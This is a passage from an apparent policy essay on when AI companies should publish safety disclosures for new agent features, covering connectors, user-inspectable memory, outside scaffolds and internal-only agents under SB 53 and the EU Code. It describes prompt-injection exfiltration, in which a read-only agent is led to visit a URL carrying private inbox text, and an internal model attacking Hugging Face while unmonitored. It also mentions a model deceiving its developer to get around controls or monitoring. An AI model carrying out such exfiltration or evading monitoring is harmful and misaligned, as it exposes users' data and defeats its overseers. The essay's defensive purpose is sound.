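**Read-only or write access.** If an agent can read a user's email but cannot send anything out, prompt injection can do little more than distort a summary, and a changelog entry is enough. If the company also lets the agent send email, an attacker could make it forward the inbox, and the company needs to publish an addendum with new attack tests.

However, an agent with a read-only connector may still be able to send data out. If the agent can open web pages, an attacker can tell it to visit an address that contains the text of a private message from the inbox. The attacker's server then records the text. The company should therefore check whether data can leave the whole system, not just what permissions the new connector has.

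**Memory that the user can inspect.** In the earlier example, each session had a 0.5% chance of leaving a harmful note, so the chance that memory held at least one reached about 63% after 200 sessions. If the user checks the notes every 20 sessions and deletes every harmful one, that chance never rises above about 10% (1 − 0.995²⁰). Being able to inspect the notes doesn't reduce the risk for a user who never opens them.

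The company still needs to publish an addendum here if users can inspect the memory, because the card describes a product without memory. The addendum should then report how often users look at their notes and whether they recognise a harmful one. Hidden memory is also harder to defend under the EU Code, whose description of harmful manipulation includes personalised targeting over many turns, particularly when people can't reasonably detect it.

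Suppose a feature causes one user in 10,000 to lose data each month. A preview with 100 testers would probably not reveal the problem, because there is only about a 1% chance that any of them loses data in the first month. Among 100 million users, about 10,000 would lose data in that month.

Opening the preview to everyone wouldn't change each person's risk or what they need to know about it, but more people would need to know. The company can tell 100 testers about the risks directly, but it should publish its results before a general release, even though SB 53 probably wouldn't require it. OpenAI did some of this with deep research, an earlier product, by running more human and automated tests before it widened access.

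### A scaffold built by an outside company

When one company builds the model and another builds the scaffold, neither has all the information. For example, on the day OpenAI launched Astra, the makers of the coding agent Devin were putting it into their own scaffold. OpenAI's announcement quotes them as reporting state-of-the-art performance on their internal testing benchmark. That result is for the combined system and comes from the scaffold's builder, not OpenAI.

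| Who | What they know best | What they could disclose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model developer | Training, capability tests and the model's own safeguards | Which scaffolds, tools and running times its assessment covers |
| Scaffold builder | Tools, permissions, approval steps and failures of the finished product | Safety tests of the finished product, and the model it used |
| Business customer | Which accounts and data the agent can reach | The risks to its own staff and clients |

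The scaffold builder should publish the main safety disclosure for a feature it adds, because it chooses the permissions and can test the result. The model developer should update its own disclosure if the scaffold reveals abilities that the developer's original tests missed. If the builder's scaffold is no stronger than the developer's, and only the permissions changed, the developer may have nothing to add.

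The rules don't divide responsibility this way. SB 53 doesn't cover a company that only builds a scaffold. OpenAI's governance framework gives integrations "into OpenAI's systems" as an example of what might require an updated Model Report. That example doesn't cover Devin's harness, but OpenAI could still count the harness as a new use of the model, or run a quick test if it had reason to believe the risk had materially changed.

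The EU Code extends further because Measure 7.6 covers material changes in integrations without limiting them to the developer's own products. But the Code requires records of how a model fits into larger systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware" of them. Signatories must also make it easier for other companies to report serious incidents to them. An incident or near miss can justify an update even if it involved only a similar model, so a failure in one company's product could require another company to re-examine its own.

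*More on SB 53* objects that a developer may not know what others have done with its model. This objection is strong when the weights are public or a customer is secretive, but much weaker for a launch partner. OpenAI knew about the Devin integration early enough to quote Devin's makers in the announcement. It could ask such partners for safety results too, and the EU Code already encourages agreements to share this kind of information.

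### Features used only inside the lab

A feature that only a company's staff can use may still harm outsiders, as happened to Hugging Face in July, even though no customer has to decide whether to turn it on. The model in that attack was unreleased, so the incident is an imperfect example of a feature on unchanged weights, but part of the problem was in the system around the model. According to Constantin, OpenAI hadn't been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A company could just as easily fail to monitor an agent built on an old model.

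OpenAI has since added monitoring designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of concerning activity, which uses roughly 20% more computation. The attack lasted about two and a half days, so such an alert could have come in the first 1% of the attack, although staff would still have had to act on it. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

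OpenAI's scope clause already covers some internal agents. For a model rated High in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". If the company expanded an agent's use from ten researchers to its entire staff, it might need stronger safeguards even if the weights and tools stayed the same.

The EU Code also covers internal use, because it defines use to include use by the signatory itself. But a company doesn't put an internal feature on the market, so it could switch the feature on first and would have a reasonable time to finish an updated report.

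For internal use, SB 53 requires a company to send the state confidential summaries instead of publishing a report. The company must also explain in its published framework how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use. It must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and the state's form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. From 2027, the state will publish a yearly anonymised report on the incidents it has reviewed.

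That account could miss serious attacks. A hack that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage would normally count as a critical safety incident only if the model had deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company without deceiving its developer might not qualify.

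Companies can tell the public more than this. OpenAI's Astra card and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) both have a section on internal deployment. But companies publish these cards when a model launches, and they may give an internal agent new tools months later.

Internet access is a sensible dividing line. If an internal agent works in a properly isolated environment, the company can usually record a new feature and include it in its next periodic report. If the company connects the same agent to the internet, it should first send the regulator a confidential assessment, then publish a summary that doesn't help attackers. If the agent harms outsiders, they need a prompt public account of what happened.

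A company's staff and any outside evaluators it invites are usually the only people who know that an internal feature exists until the company publishes something about it. OpenAI's framework lets any employee raise concerns about a possible violation, but that helps only if the employee has heard about the feature.
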